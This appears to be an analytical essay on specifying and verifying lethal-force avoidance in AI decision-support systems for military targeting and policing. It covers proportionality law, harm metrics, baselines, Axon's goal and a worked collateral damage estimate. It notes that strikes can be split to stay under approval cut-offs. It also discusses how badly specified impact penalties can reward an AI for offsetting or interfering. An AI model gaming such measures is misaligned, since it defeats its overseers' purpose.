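# Avoiding Lethal Force as an Objective for AI Decision-Support Systems: Specification and Verification

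## Decision-support systems and the rules on lethal force

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that gives a person information, scores or recommendations, while the person formally makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems for supply and maintenance, for forecasting what an enemy will do, and for choosing whom or what to attack. Police forces use software that scores people, places and events to help decide where officers go. Some of the decisions these systems support kill people, and makers and users of the software often say that it will reduce deaths. This aim, lethal-force avoidance, is for force to kill fewer people with the system in use than it would have without it.

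Militaries have used computerised decision aids for decades. The older ones follow fixed rules and always return the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which an algorithm extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Most of the present argument is about these newer systems.

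Blanchard and Bruun (2025), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies armed conflict and arms control, compare decision-support systems (DSS) with autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. They note that a DSS can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action such as attacking a particular target. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it classifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a DSS harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

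The same system can be a DSS or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun add that an operator who passively approves whatever appears on the screen has in effect turned a DSS into an autonomous weapon.

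### One recommendation in a targeting cycle

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several into four phases. First, commanders set the overall goals, and staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Forces then carry out the mission, and analysts assess the results. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into each other. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission, whereas a DSS can contribute to every phase, although its use in setting goals is still largely an aspiration.

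The following example is invented, but researchers have described each of the uses in it. A system collects mobile phone signals, satellite images and social media posts from a city. It compares one man's movements and contacts with those of people whom analysts already suspect of belonging to an armed group, finds a close match, and gives him a high score. The score puts his name on a list of proposed targets. An analyst checks the name. A second program estimates how many civilians are in the building where he sleeps, a third proposes a munition, and a fourth tracks his phone and alerts the operators when he gets home. The commander receives a name, a score, a casualty estimate and a suggested weapon. The commander decides that the man is a lawful target and that the expected harm to his neighbours is acceptable, and an aircraft drops the bomb.

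The score in this chain measures resemblance, and a taxi driver who regularly carries fighters may closely resemble them in phone data. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that when several systems feed a single decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process. Here the casualty estimate would take the first program's classification as given. If that program misclassified the driver as a fighter, the forecast of civilian deaths would not include his.

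### One recommendation in a police dispatch

The facts of *Barnes v. Felix*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2025, show how quickly a record can lead to a death. On 28 April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, received a radio alert about a car with unpaid tolls. He spotted the car and turned on his emergency lights, and the driver, Ashtian Barnes, pulled over. Barnes said that he didn't have his licence with him and that the car was a rental in his girlfriend's name. While Barnes searched through papers, Felix told him several times to stop "digging around" and remarked that he smelled marijuana. Less than two minutes into the stop, Felix ordered him out. Barnes turned the ignition back on and the car began to move. Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired twice, with his head above the roof and unable to see inside. The car stopped about five seconds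 after it had started moving, and Barnes died at the scene.

The Court did not describe how the alert came about, and nothing in the case suggests that AI was involved. But suppose that software had read the number plate, matched it to the toll records, and scored the chance that the driver was armed or would flee, and that a dispatcher had passed on the words "high risk" to the officer. The score would help determine whether the officer stopped the driver over a toll debt, and it would shape what the officer expected when the driver started rummaging.

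This imaginary dispatch system recommends where to go and what to look out for, and any force arises from the encounter between two people. The system could therefore raise or lower the number of deaths without any part of it recommending force. In the military chain, by contrast, the recommendation concerns an attack from the outset.

### The law in war

The central limit on civilian deaths in attacks is the rule of proportionality. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibit an attack if the expected incidental death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". According to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025, but the United States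 signed without ratifying and Israel has not signed. Their absence matters less because the rule is also part of customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do. In their study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that state practice establishes the rule for both conflicts between states and civil wars.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the rule tie the judgement to what the attacker could foresee, so the number of people an attack actually kills does not determine whether it was lawful. "Excessive" requires a comparison between lives and military advantage. The treaty gives no ratio for that comparison, though several people have tried to calculate one. Only harm to civilians counts in the comparison, not the deaths of the enemy fighters under attack.

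Article 57 adds a duty of precaution. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how the law of war applies to cyber operations, stresses that this duty holds whether or not the expected harm is excessive. Suppose a commander expects a strike on an ammunition depot to kill three civilians and judges that number not to be excessive. If waiting until night would reduce the expected deaths to one without any military disadvantage, the commander should wait. If nothing feasible would reduce them further, the strike may lawfully go ahead even though the commander foresees the remaining death.

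The duty depends heavily on the word "feasible", which lawyers read as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, argues that if an armed force adopts an AI system that leaves minutes for checks that used to take hours, it cannot then claim that it had no time to check. This reading of the duty seems right, although it leaves open how much time a commander facing a real emergency would have had without the system.

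### The law in policing

The main international text on police use of force is the 1990 UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. Principle 9 allows officers to use firearms against people only for a short list of purposes, chiefly defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. It sets a higher threshold for intentional killing, which is allowed only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but many lawyers and courts regard their key norms as binding international law, as the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes.

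American constitutional law is more permissive. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment requires an officer's use of force to be "objectively reasonable" from the standpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. An officer who was mistaken about the danger can still meet this test if the mistake was reasonable.

Barnes's mother sued, and the lower courts ruled for Felix because they looked only at the two seconds before his first shot, when he was clinging to a moving car. On 15 May 2025 a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that reasonableness depends on the "totality of the circumstances" and that this inquiry has no time limit. Earlier events known to the officer can explain why ambiguous behaviour looked threatening, or why it should have looked innocent. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether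 the shooting was lawful. It also left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger, here Felix's jump onto the car, counts against him.

Under the decision, a system's "high risk" label for a driver is one of the circumstances if the officer knows about it, although the Court did not consider scored dispatches. A wrong label could therefore help to justify a shot that would otherwise look unreasonable. A "low risk" label could count against an officer who fired.

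Many American police departments restrict force more than the Constitution requires. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Authorization and Standard for the Use of Force* draws on policies that its researchers collected in 2023 from the 100 largest US cities. Of those cities' departments, 48% had some version of a "necessary" standard, and 79% required officers to try de-escalation before force. California changed its legal standard for deadly force from reasonableness to necessity in 2019. The American Law Institute's *ALI Use of Force Guidelines* (2017) go further and recommend that agencies require officers to "actively seek to avoid using force whenever possible and appropriate". Police policies also use the term "proportionality", meaning that force should match the threat a person poses, not that bystanders' lives should be balanced against an operational gain.

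"Avoid lethal force" therefore describes two different aims. In war, it can only mean keeping civilian deaths low in attacks that will go ahead, and the law accepts some of those deaths in advance. In policing, under the necessity standard, it means finding a way to avoid any death, including the suspect's, unless killing is the only way to protect life. A targeting system could recommend lawful strikes on a hundred fighters a day and fully achieve the military aim, while a police system that contributed to one avoidable shooting would have failed at the policing aim. The setting does not always determine which aim applies, because human rights law continues to apply in wartime, as Human Rights Watch points out.

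### Would such systems reduce harm?

The argument that decision-support systems (DSS) would reduce harm to civilians rests mostly on information. Some civilians die because the attacker did not know they were there, and software can search more sources than a human staff can. The ICRC accepts this argument, with conditions. It says that careful use of a DSS may allow faster and fuller analysis, and so improve compliance with the law and lower the risk to civilians. For example, a DSS could gather open-source information about where civilians are or help planners choose a weapon that will do less incidental damage. The ICRC also wants armed forces to build tools mainly for protection, such as software that tracks civilian populations and alerts troops to their presence, or that recognises the emblems of hospitals and aid workers. In every case, a human must still make the legal determination.

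In public, armed forces talk more about speed than about reducing harm. Blanchard and Bruun cite a 2024 article in the trade outlet Defense One about special operators who hope that AI can reduce civilian deaths, but the official claims that Human Rights Watch collected emphasize speed and lethality. British forces presented ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that they tried out in Estonia in 2025, as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. Senior American officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the tempo and scale of the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Some critics of that campaign blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties. The official statements do not prove that the systems' designers had no aim of reducing harm.

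Speed is also a main argument against these systems. Blanchard and Bruun argue that faster decisions expose civilians to more attacks in a short period, and to attacks that happen before anyone has discovered that civilians are present. The ICRC also worries that, because enemies deceive and adapt, the data a system learned from before a war may stop being representative soon after the war starts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows stronger under stress, and the ICRC fears that the person who formally decides will become a "human rubber stamp". Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly object to the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many reported cases the software appears to have weakened it.

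The organisations draw different conclusions from these risks. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards such as meaningful human control in place. It argues that these systems are being adopted faster than they are tested, and that the testing is now happening on the battlefield. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a separate diplomatic process for DSS, and take no position on a ban. The ICRC's position is less clear. Its 2025 submission sets out conditions for acceptable use, but in its *Frequently asked questions*, a page for general readers, the ICRC says more bluntly that new military technologies, including AI, "often increase risks and cause significant harm".

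Part of this disagreement may arise because the two sides are counting different things. Suppose a system halves the expected civilian deaths per strike but allows three times as many strikes. If all of them are carried out, total expected civilian deaths rise by half. An officer who cites the fall in deaths per strike and a campaigner who cites the rise in total deaths would both be correct. They could still reasonably disagree about whether the extra strikes shorten the war and so prevent later deaths.

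Before anyone can say that a system avoids lethal force, its designers would have to specify that aim precisely enough for a machine to optimise it, and someone would have to verify that the system achieves it in service. The designers would have to state whose deaths count, which legal standard applies, and what alternative the system has to outperform. Verification is difficult because an investigator can try to count the people who died after a recommendation, but cannot observe how many would have died without it.

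## Defining harm: what is counted, for whom, and against which baseline

To test the claim that software reduces harm, evaluators must first quantify harm. They must decide which deaths and injuries to count, whose to count, over what period and per what unit, and then choose a baseline for comparison. Different choices can make the same system look protective or deadly.

### Which deaths, and whose

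A count of deaths leaves out the many people who survive force with lost limbs or brain damage. Suppose a program for choosing munitions cuts monthly civilian deaths from 10 to 8, while amputations rise from 20 to 60. Anyone who calls this an improvement has at least implicitly weighed amputations against deaths, and the proportionality rule does not specify what the weights should be.

The choice of whose deaths to count can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose planners can bomb a house or send soldiers to raid it. They expect the bomb to kill three civilians and no soldiers, and the raid to kill one civilian and three soldiers. The raid is better if only civilians count, but the bomb is better if soldiers count equally, because the raid kills four people in total. The fighters inside might survive a raid as prisoners, so counting them could change the order again. Commanders care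 about their own troops as well as civilians, and a program that reports a single total would not show them the tradeoff between the two.

Published counts of police officers' deaths differ for similar reasons. The FBI counted 53 officers killed by offenders in 2025 and another 28 who died in accidents. The *2025 End-of-Year Preliminary Law Enforcement Officers Fatalities Report* (2026), an article on the trade site Officer.com, lists 111 deaths in the line of duty, 44 of them from gunfire. A study of whether a dispatch program protects officers from attack needs a count like the FBI's 53, because the 111 includes many traffic deaths.

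Counts of people killed by police also differ in which deaths they include. Campaign Zero is an advocacy group that runs the Mapping Police Violence database. Its *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) includes bystanders and hostages who die from police force, and drivers who die after a police car deliberately rams them. A count of police shootings would leave out those drivers.

### Over what period, and per what

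Some people die long after being shot, so anyone counting deaths by year must choose between the year of the shooting and the year of death. *Law Enforcement Officers Shot in the Line of Duty*, from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, includes officers who died in 2025 of wounds from an earlier year. If a police force introduced a system in January, this method would count a February death from a shooting the previous November against the system. A longer window for counting deaths matters more in war. When a strike cuts a hospital's electricity, patients may die weeks later, and an assessment that closes after a day will miss them. Supporters of faster targeting also want a longer window, to include the deaths that a shorter war would prevent. Both requests are reasonable, but evaluators should fix the window before seeing any results.

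Totals also change after publication. In January 2026, Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) reported at least 1,201 people killed by US police in 2025, down from 1,271 in 2024. A month later, Campaign Zero reported 1,314 for 2025 and 1,383 for 2024, from the same database. Campaign Zero warns that its totals rise as late reports come in, which may explain part of the gap. Both pairs of figures show a fall of about 5%, but comparing the January figure for 2025 with the February figure for 2024 would give a fall of 13%. Some deaths also appear in no database, which adds to the error.

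The denominator, the quantity by which an analyst divides the number of deaths, causes the most confusion. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes in a campaign and kills 50 civilians, or 0.5 per strike. After it adopts a targeting system, deaths per strike fall to 0.3, but it carries out 300 strikes and kills 90 civilians. The rate describes a typical strike, so it can fall even when the total for the whole campaign rises.

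Neither figure shows whether the system saved lives, because that depends on how many strikes the air force would have carried out without it. If it would have carried out all 300, then at the old rate of one death per two strikes, 150 people would have died, and the system saved 60 lives. If it would have carried out only 100, 50 people would have died, and the system led to 40 more deaths.

The rate could have fallen without any strike becoming safer. The original 100 strikes might still kill 50 people, while the system adds 200 strikes on more isolated targets that kill an average of 0.2 people each. The added strikes would kill 40 people, so the total would again be 90 and the average would again be 0.3 per strike. An investigator can detect this only by comparing similar strikes from before and after the system was introduced, such as those on houses in equally crowded districts.

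Some denominators are also easy to inflate. An air force that starts counting each three-bomb attack as three strikes instead of one cuts its deaths per strike by two thirds without killing fewer people. Police who make thousands of extra stops for broken tail lights will lower their deaths per stop.

Campaign Zero divides police killings by the number of residents, which police can't inflate. The Los Angeles and New York police departments killed the most people in 2025 (19 and 16, respectively), but Orlando's had the highest rate of any large city's police, killing 7 people in a city of 320,000, or 2.19 per 100,000 residents. At that rate, the Los Angeles police would have killed about 85 people and the New York police about 186. This rate measures the risk to residents, but we can learn little from it about how officers behave during encounters, because it also depends on how many encounters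 there are.

### Harm as a comparison of outcomes

Totals and rates don't show whether a particular person who died would have died anyway. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, which are what would happen in a given case under each possible decision, including those nobody took. For each person, let Y(old) be 1 if the person would die under current practice and 0 if they would live, and define Y(new) the same way for the new system. The new system spares a person if Y(old) = 1 and Y(new) = 0, and harms a person if Y(old) = 0 and Y(new) = 1. People who would live under both or die under both are neither spared nor harmed. The change in total deaths is therefore the number harmed minus the number spared.

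This is a simple case of the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes as the most widely accepted definition. The account compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been had the agent not acted. If U is a person's well-being, the harm is U(alternative) − U(actual) when positive and zero otherwise. A negative difference is a benefit. The account records benefits separately, so a benefit to one person does not cancel a harm to another.

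Inaction is often the wrong baseline for measuring harm. If a dispatcher sends nobody to a stabbing and the victim dies, that baseline shows no harm, yet many people would say the dispatcher harmed the victim. Others would say the dispatcher only failed to help. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm against a specified default action or policy. If the default is to send an officer, the dispatcher counts as having harmed the victim.

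Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that a person can suffer harm even when the alternative would have been no better. Suppose that a program wrongly flags a shopkeeper as a fighter at nine o'clock, and a strike kills him. Without that program, another unit's program would have flagged him at ten, with the same result. If well-being depends only on whether he survives the day, the comparative account implies that the first program did him no harm, a conclusion most people would reject.

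Beckers, Chockler and Halpern solve this by asking what actually caused the death. Their *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines a cause by three conditions. The event and the outcome must both have happened. Replacing the event with an alternative, while holding some other facts as they actually were, must change the outcome. And no smaller part of the event may meet the first two conditions alone. In the shopkeeper's case, the second program never flagged him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first flag, he lives, so the first flag caused his death.

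In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add a default level of well-being to their account of harm, and a person is harmed only if the outcome leaves them below it. An officer who drives past a stranded motorist without offering a lift does not harm her if she gets home safely, even though a lift would have been nicer. Apart from this default, they say, their account differs from the comparative one only where changing the action would have left the person no better or worse off. Richens and colleagues accept that such cases seem to count against the comparative account, but reply that the same puzzles arise in the study of causation generally and that a formal causal analysis can resolve them while keeping the comparison.

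The comparative account seems better for checking whether a system reduces deaths. The shopkeeper dies with or without the first program, so withdrawing that program alone would not lower the death toll. But if the same account were used to decide who is responsible, the first program's supplier could escape blame by pointing to the second program. The causal account does not allow this. Under both accounts, somebody must still choose a default action or a default level of well-being, and that choice can determine the result.

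### Two policies with the same death toll

Suppose that 100 people live near the targets of a planned operation, and that 10 of them would die under current practice. Two new policies would each reduce expected deaths to 8.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have died and now live | 2 | 7 |
| People who would have lived and now die | 0 | 5 |
| Total deaths | 8 | 8 |

Policy A harms nobody compared with current practice. Policy B spares more people but kills five who would otherwise have lived.

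Someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent between the policies. One argument for this view is that if nobody can predict who will be among the five, each of the 100 people faces an 8% risk under either policy and would prefer that to 10%. The argument fails if the five all come from one street whose residents could have known in advance that the new policy was worse for them. It is also weak in policing under the necessity standard, which requires each killing to be justified separately, regardless of lives saved elsewhere.

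Data generally can't show how many people die under a new policy who would have survived under the old one, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome under both. Suppose an ideal experiment randomly assigned thousands of similar people to each policy, and 10% died under the old policy and 8% under the new one. Out of every 100 people, the new policy could have harmed any number from 0 to 8, as long as it spared two more than it harmed. A larger experiment would estimate the two death rates more precisely but would not narrow that range.

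Breaking the results down by group can reveal harm that the total hides. Suppose that 50 of the people live in the east of the city and 50 in the west. Deaths rise from 2 to 7 in the east and fall from 8 to 1 in the west. The total falls from 10 to 8, but the policy kills at least five people in the east who would have lived without it. Average conditional risk builds on this idea by measuring the share of the population in groups that a new rule is expected to leave worse off. A fall in deaths in both halves of the city would not show that nobody was harmed, because the policy could still kill some people while sparing a larger number.

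Knowing how a system works can sometimes fill the gap. If software can only cancel strikes that commanders have already approved, and nobody replaces the cancelled strikes, then no civilian dies in a strike because of the software. Someone would have to check the assumption about replacements.

### Choosing the baseline

All of these calculations need a baseline. For example, a system might recommend a plan of attack that would kill 8 civilians. Current practice would kill 10, the best available plan, a night attack with smaller bombs, would kill 5, and not attacking would kill none. The system's plan would then cause 2 fewer deaths than current practice, 3 more than the best available plan, and 8 more than not attacking.

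Researchers in AI safety have studied a similar choice while trying to stop machines from causing damage that nobody thought to prohibit. One approach is an impact measure, a penalty that grows as the machine's actions move the world away from a baseline. The machine then maximises its reward for the task minus some multiple of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), list bad incentives that a poor design creates:

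- Interference is an incentive to stop changes that have nothing to do with the machine. If the baseline is the state of a city this morning, families who flee at noon count as a deviation, and the machine gains by keeping them at home.
- Offsetting is an incentive to undo a good result. Suppose that the baseline is what would have happened without the machine, and that a family would have died. Once the machine has earned its reward for warning them, it can reduce its penalty by leading them back into danger.
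- Magnitude insensitivity means that the penalty stops growing as the damage gets worse. If a system pays the same penalty for one civilian death as for fifty, it has no reason to prevent the other forty-nine.

A simple count of additional deaths would not reward a machine for leading the family back, because it penalises only changes for the worse. It can still mislead if the baseline is no action, because nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without an attack. A developer who predicts that the enemy would have killed 50 civilians can describe an attack that kills 8 as saving 42.

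To prevent offsetting, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020 that the machine compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on, as Lindner and colleagues recount in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). Once the family is safe, doing nothing leaves them safe, so leading them back counts as damage. But doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a bend leaves the road, so the machine would receive no penalty for a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default for the car, but they concede that it is hard to define such a default for every task.

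An evaluation that restarts the comparison at each step will also treat danger that the system helped create as part of the background, unless it follows the later consequences of every earlier step. The lower courts in the Barnes case made a similar mistake by considering only the two seconds before the shooting, when doing nothing looked very dangerous for the officer. A few seconds earlier, the officer could have avoided that danger by staying on the ground.

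Some impact measures count lost options instead of physical changes. Relative reachability is the average reduction, compared with the baseline, in the machine's ability to bring about each state of the world. Attainable utility tracks the machine's ability to pursue other goals. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, treats both as versions of one formula that compares values with a baseline, so the baseline problem affects both. These measures suit irreversible harms such as death, but they also count minor ones such as a broken window. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, but a person must again decide what matters. The machine's description of the world must also include the people at risk, because if it omits civilians, killing them does not change the measured impact.

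As a baseline, current practice is easier to observe than inaction, but an armed force controls it. If the force has just loosened its limits on civilian deaths, almost any new tool will look humane by comparison. The baseline can also slip over time, because a system becomes current practice once it is in service, and its successor only has to improve on it.

The best available alternative is the baseline closest to the law of war's duty of precaution, but the result depends on who lists the alternatives. If the software lists three bombs and leaves out the option of waiting until dark, the least deadly bomb will look like the best plan available. A critic can skew the comparison the other way by listing weapons the unit doesn't have.

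The most defensible baseline for judging whether a system has helped is probably current practice over a period that evaluators chose before the system arrived. Whether anyone should use the system is a separate question, and the best feasible alternative is a fairer baseline for answering it.

### Axon's goal of halving gun deaths

Many of these choices affect a public goal set by Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun weapon. Axon also sells body cameras, dispatch software and AI tools that give officers information, so its products include decision-support systems. In October 2022 it announced that it aimed to halve gun-related deaths between police and the public in the United States by 2033 (Axon, 2022). The count covers deaths of both civilians and officers. Axon pays for the research, and the Institute for Intergovernmental Research, a non-profit organisation, compiles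 the data.

The baseline is 2022, when 1,142 civilians and 59 officers died, according to Axon's database page. Axon (2023) set the target at fewer than 600 deaths a year, about half of that 1,201 total. When it announced the goal, Axon had used other databases, which showed 1,118 deaths in 2021, half of which is 559. Axon later described the losses in 2021 and 2022 as similar, so much of the difference between the two totals probably comes from the new way of counting. The change of source raised the target by about 40 deaths a year.

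Axon's target is strict in that it counts total deaths, so population growth doesn't make it easier to reach. But it adds officers and civilians together. If 480 civilians and 118 officers died in 2032, Axon would have met its goal even though twice as many officers died as in 2022.

The goal also leaves out every death without a gunshot. Everytown Research's *90 percent of people killed by on-duty police are with a firearm* (2026) uses data from 2021 to 2025, and by its figure a gun-only count would miss about a tenth of those deaths. Campaign Zero attributes 87% of the deaths in 2025 to gunfire, with about 170 people dying in other ways. Vehicles and Tasers were each involved in 8% of the deaths, with some overlap because officers sometimes used more than one kind of force. The share involving Tasers had risen since 2024, though not by a statistically significant amount. The goal also leaves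 out some officers' deaths, since offenders used firearms in 79.6% of the incidents in which they killed officers in 2025.

Axon's measure counts gun deaths but leaves out Taser deaths, which matters because Axon hopes that officers will use Tasers in place of guns. Suppose they do so in 100 encounters that would otherwise have ended in fatal shootings, and 5 people die from the Taser. Gun deaths fall by 100 and total deaths by 95. If officers also use their new Tasers on people they would previously have talked down, and 10 of those people die, total deaths fall by only 85, but Axon's measure still shows a drop of 100.

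Axon's latest figures use a different baseline. In the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), chief executive Rick Smith writes that deaths in 2025 fell nearly 10% "from their peak", the first movement in the right direction. His letter gives no count and does not compare 2025 with 2022. If the peak was 1,334 deaths, a 10% fall would only return deaths to the 2022 level, and if the peak was higher, deaths would still be above that level.

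Smith concedes that it is "too early to claim direct causation". He mentions a county sheriff's office that reported 42% fewer shootings by deputies and partly credited Tasers and virtual-reality training. One agency, chosen by the seller from among its customers, is weak evidence. Campaign Zero's director credits activism for the 5% fall in police killings in the same year, and we can't tell from a national total which of them is right.

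Axon has a financial interest in how people define the problem. Government Technology's *Axon Aims to Reduce Police Shooting Deaths Via New Database* says that success is "unlikely to harm the company's bottom line". In 2021 Axon reviewed 500 fatal police shootings and found that in 80% of them the officers had backup, stood within 40 feet and had a clear line to the person they shot, a finding it used in designing a new Taser. As of November 2023, its database showed that officers had used a Taser in 10% of the fatal shootings it covered. But a database of fatal shootings leaves out encounters that a Taser ended without a death and those in which only a Taser killed someone, so it can't show how often Tasers prevent shootings or how many people they kill.

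The goal still has substance, because guns cause most of the deaths and an outside organisation does the counting. The National Policing Institute's *Moonshot Research Partner* describes a project, due to run until April 2027, to help Axon find sound ways to assess progress. According to the description, existing national databases contain measurement errors and use inconsistent units of analysis. The project's design is non-experimental, so it will be hard to separate the effect of Tasers from the effects of other changes. Axon could remove much of the doubt about its definition by publishing deaths from all kinds of police force each year, with Taser deaths listed separately, and comparing them with 2022.

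## Turning proportionality into a calculation

A commander deciding whether an attack is lawful compares the civilian harm expected from it with the expected military advantage, rather than comparing its death toll with a baseline. Several researchers have tried to write this comparison as a formula that a machine could apply. Most of them had autonomous weapons in mind, but a DSS could use the same formulas. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, say that a commander could use the proportionality part of their design as an adviser and do everything else personally.

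### The three parts of the test

Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, divides the proportionality test into three steps: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and judging whether the damage is excessive. A different person can carry out each step, so a machine could do one without being able to do the others.

For the first step, a machine needs data on where civilians are, how well nearby buildings would withstand the strike, and what the weapon does. Zając calls this physics rather than ethics, and notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons accept that software can make a basic estimate. The estimate is harder when a strike also causes later deaths, for example by cutting off electricity. Lawyers disagree about whether such deaths count, but Zając thinks that ethically they clearly do. He suggests giving the machine a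 list of essential sites, such as power stations, since these rarely move. The list would work less well for recent sites, such as a clinic that opened in a school last week.

Military advantage is much harder to estimate. According to the standard commentary on Additional Protocol I, it can consist only of ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened. The value of either depends on the plan. Destroying one tank may matter little, unless it is blocking the road a major offensive is about to use. To estimate that value, a machine would need the commander's plan and a forecast of the campaign with and without the tank. Zając points out that no engine can score a position in war as a chess engine scores a board. Soldiers in combat manage with cruder reasons, such as that the tank might kill them or costs far more than the missile.

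Even perfect estimates would not complete the third step, because the two sides have no common unit. One side consists of deaths, injuries and ruined homes, and the other of tanks and ground. Scoring both from 0 to 10 doesn't help much, since somebody still has to decide how many points a tank is worth.

In a few cases, both the military advantage and the civilian harm can be measured in lives. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that a nation should give roughly equal weight to the lives of its own soldiers and those of enemy civilians. Zając applies this to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men and fired missiles at a building that he knew contained a mother and child. If the two men would otherwise have died, the attack was roughly acceptable by Hurka's standard, but it would not have been if two mothers and four children had been inside. However, commanders can seldom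 say how many lives an attack will save.

Another option is to avoid numbers. The lawyer J.D. Wright proposed rating both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. An attack with substantial advantage and marginal harm counts as proportionate, and the reverse counts as disproportionate. When the ratings match, Wright treats the attack as proportionate but advises against it in counterinsurgency. Zając thinks this gives better guidance than the law does, but only replaces one vague term, "excessive", with another, "moderate".

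A programmer must also decide how the program treats doubtful cases. On the usual legal reading, an attack does not violate the rule if its proportionality is merely doubtful. The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that attackers should not attack unless the attack is clearly proportionate. Two programs with identical estimates could therefore give opposite answers on every borderline strike, depending on which standard they apply.

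### How a collateral damage estimate is made

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast, made before a strike, of the civilian casualties and damage it will cause. Armed forces already use software for this, though they often classify the details. In simplified form, and with invented numbers, an estimate of deaths might go like this:

1. Planners locate the target on imagery and mark the civilian buildings around it.
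2. They choose a weapon and work out the area in which it could kill people. Here that area includes 400 square metres of floor space in a block of flats.
3. They look up how many people are likely to be there at that hour. If the table gives 5 people per 100 square metres at night, the affected area holds 20.
4. They multiply by the share of those people whom the weapon would probably kill. At 40%, the estimate is 8 deaths.
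5. They change the weapon, the aiming point or the time, and repeat. A smaller bomb that affects 100 square metres gives an estimate of 2 deaths. The original bomb by day, when the table gives 1 person per 100 square metres, gives 1.6.

American forces have used a Population Density Reference Table for the third step and a program nicknamed "Bugsplat" to estimate harm from imagery and other data.

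The fifth step can save lives because it lets planners compare ways of attacking the same target. The least reliable part of the estimate is usually the table. If families who fled another district have doubled the number of people in the flats, the right estimate for the original night attack is 16, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. These models also often leave out secondary explosions, which matter a great deal when the target is an ammunition store.

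### How a cut-off works

Some armed forces compare the estimate with a non-combatant cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is refused. In the policy note *Proportionality under Pressure*, the international lawyer Dorsey (2025) explains that a strike below the cut-off may go ahead without higher approval or extra legal checks. The United States and several of its allies have used cut-offs, and Israel has reportedly used them in Gaza.

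If the cut-off is 15 deaths, a local commander can approve a strike with an estimate of 14 on a lookout post that the enemy could replace in an afternoon. A strike on the headquarters directing an assault on a city has an estimate of 16, so it cannot go ahead unless a more senior officer approves it. The legal test would probably give the opposite results, since 14 deaths look plainly excessive for the lookout post, while 16 may not be excessive for the headquarters. The cut-off gets both cases wrong because it does not take military advantage into account.

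Defenders of the cut-off can fairly reply that it was never meant to be the legal test. It determines which officer must review a strike, and a commander should still reject the attack on the lookout post. Some armed forces also set different cut-offs for different kinds of target, which takes rough account of military advantage. In the campaign against Islamic State, American cut-offs varied with the type of target and the density of the area. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine.

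A cut-off also doesn't account for precautions. The 14-death strike stays under the limit even if waiting until dark would reduce the estimate to 2. Because the limit applies to each strike, a unit could stay under it by dividing an attack expected to kill 24 people into two strikes of 12. The error in the population table could also produce an estimate of 8 deaths that should have been 16, and the strike would not be referred to a senior officer.

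### Arkin's ethical governor

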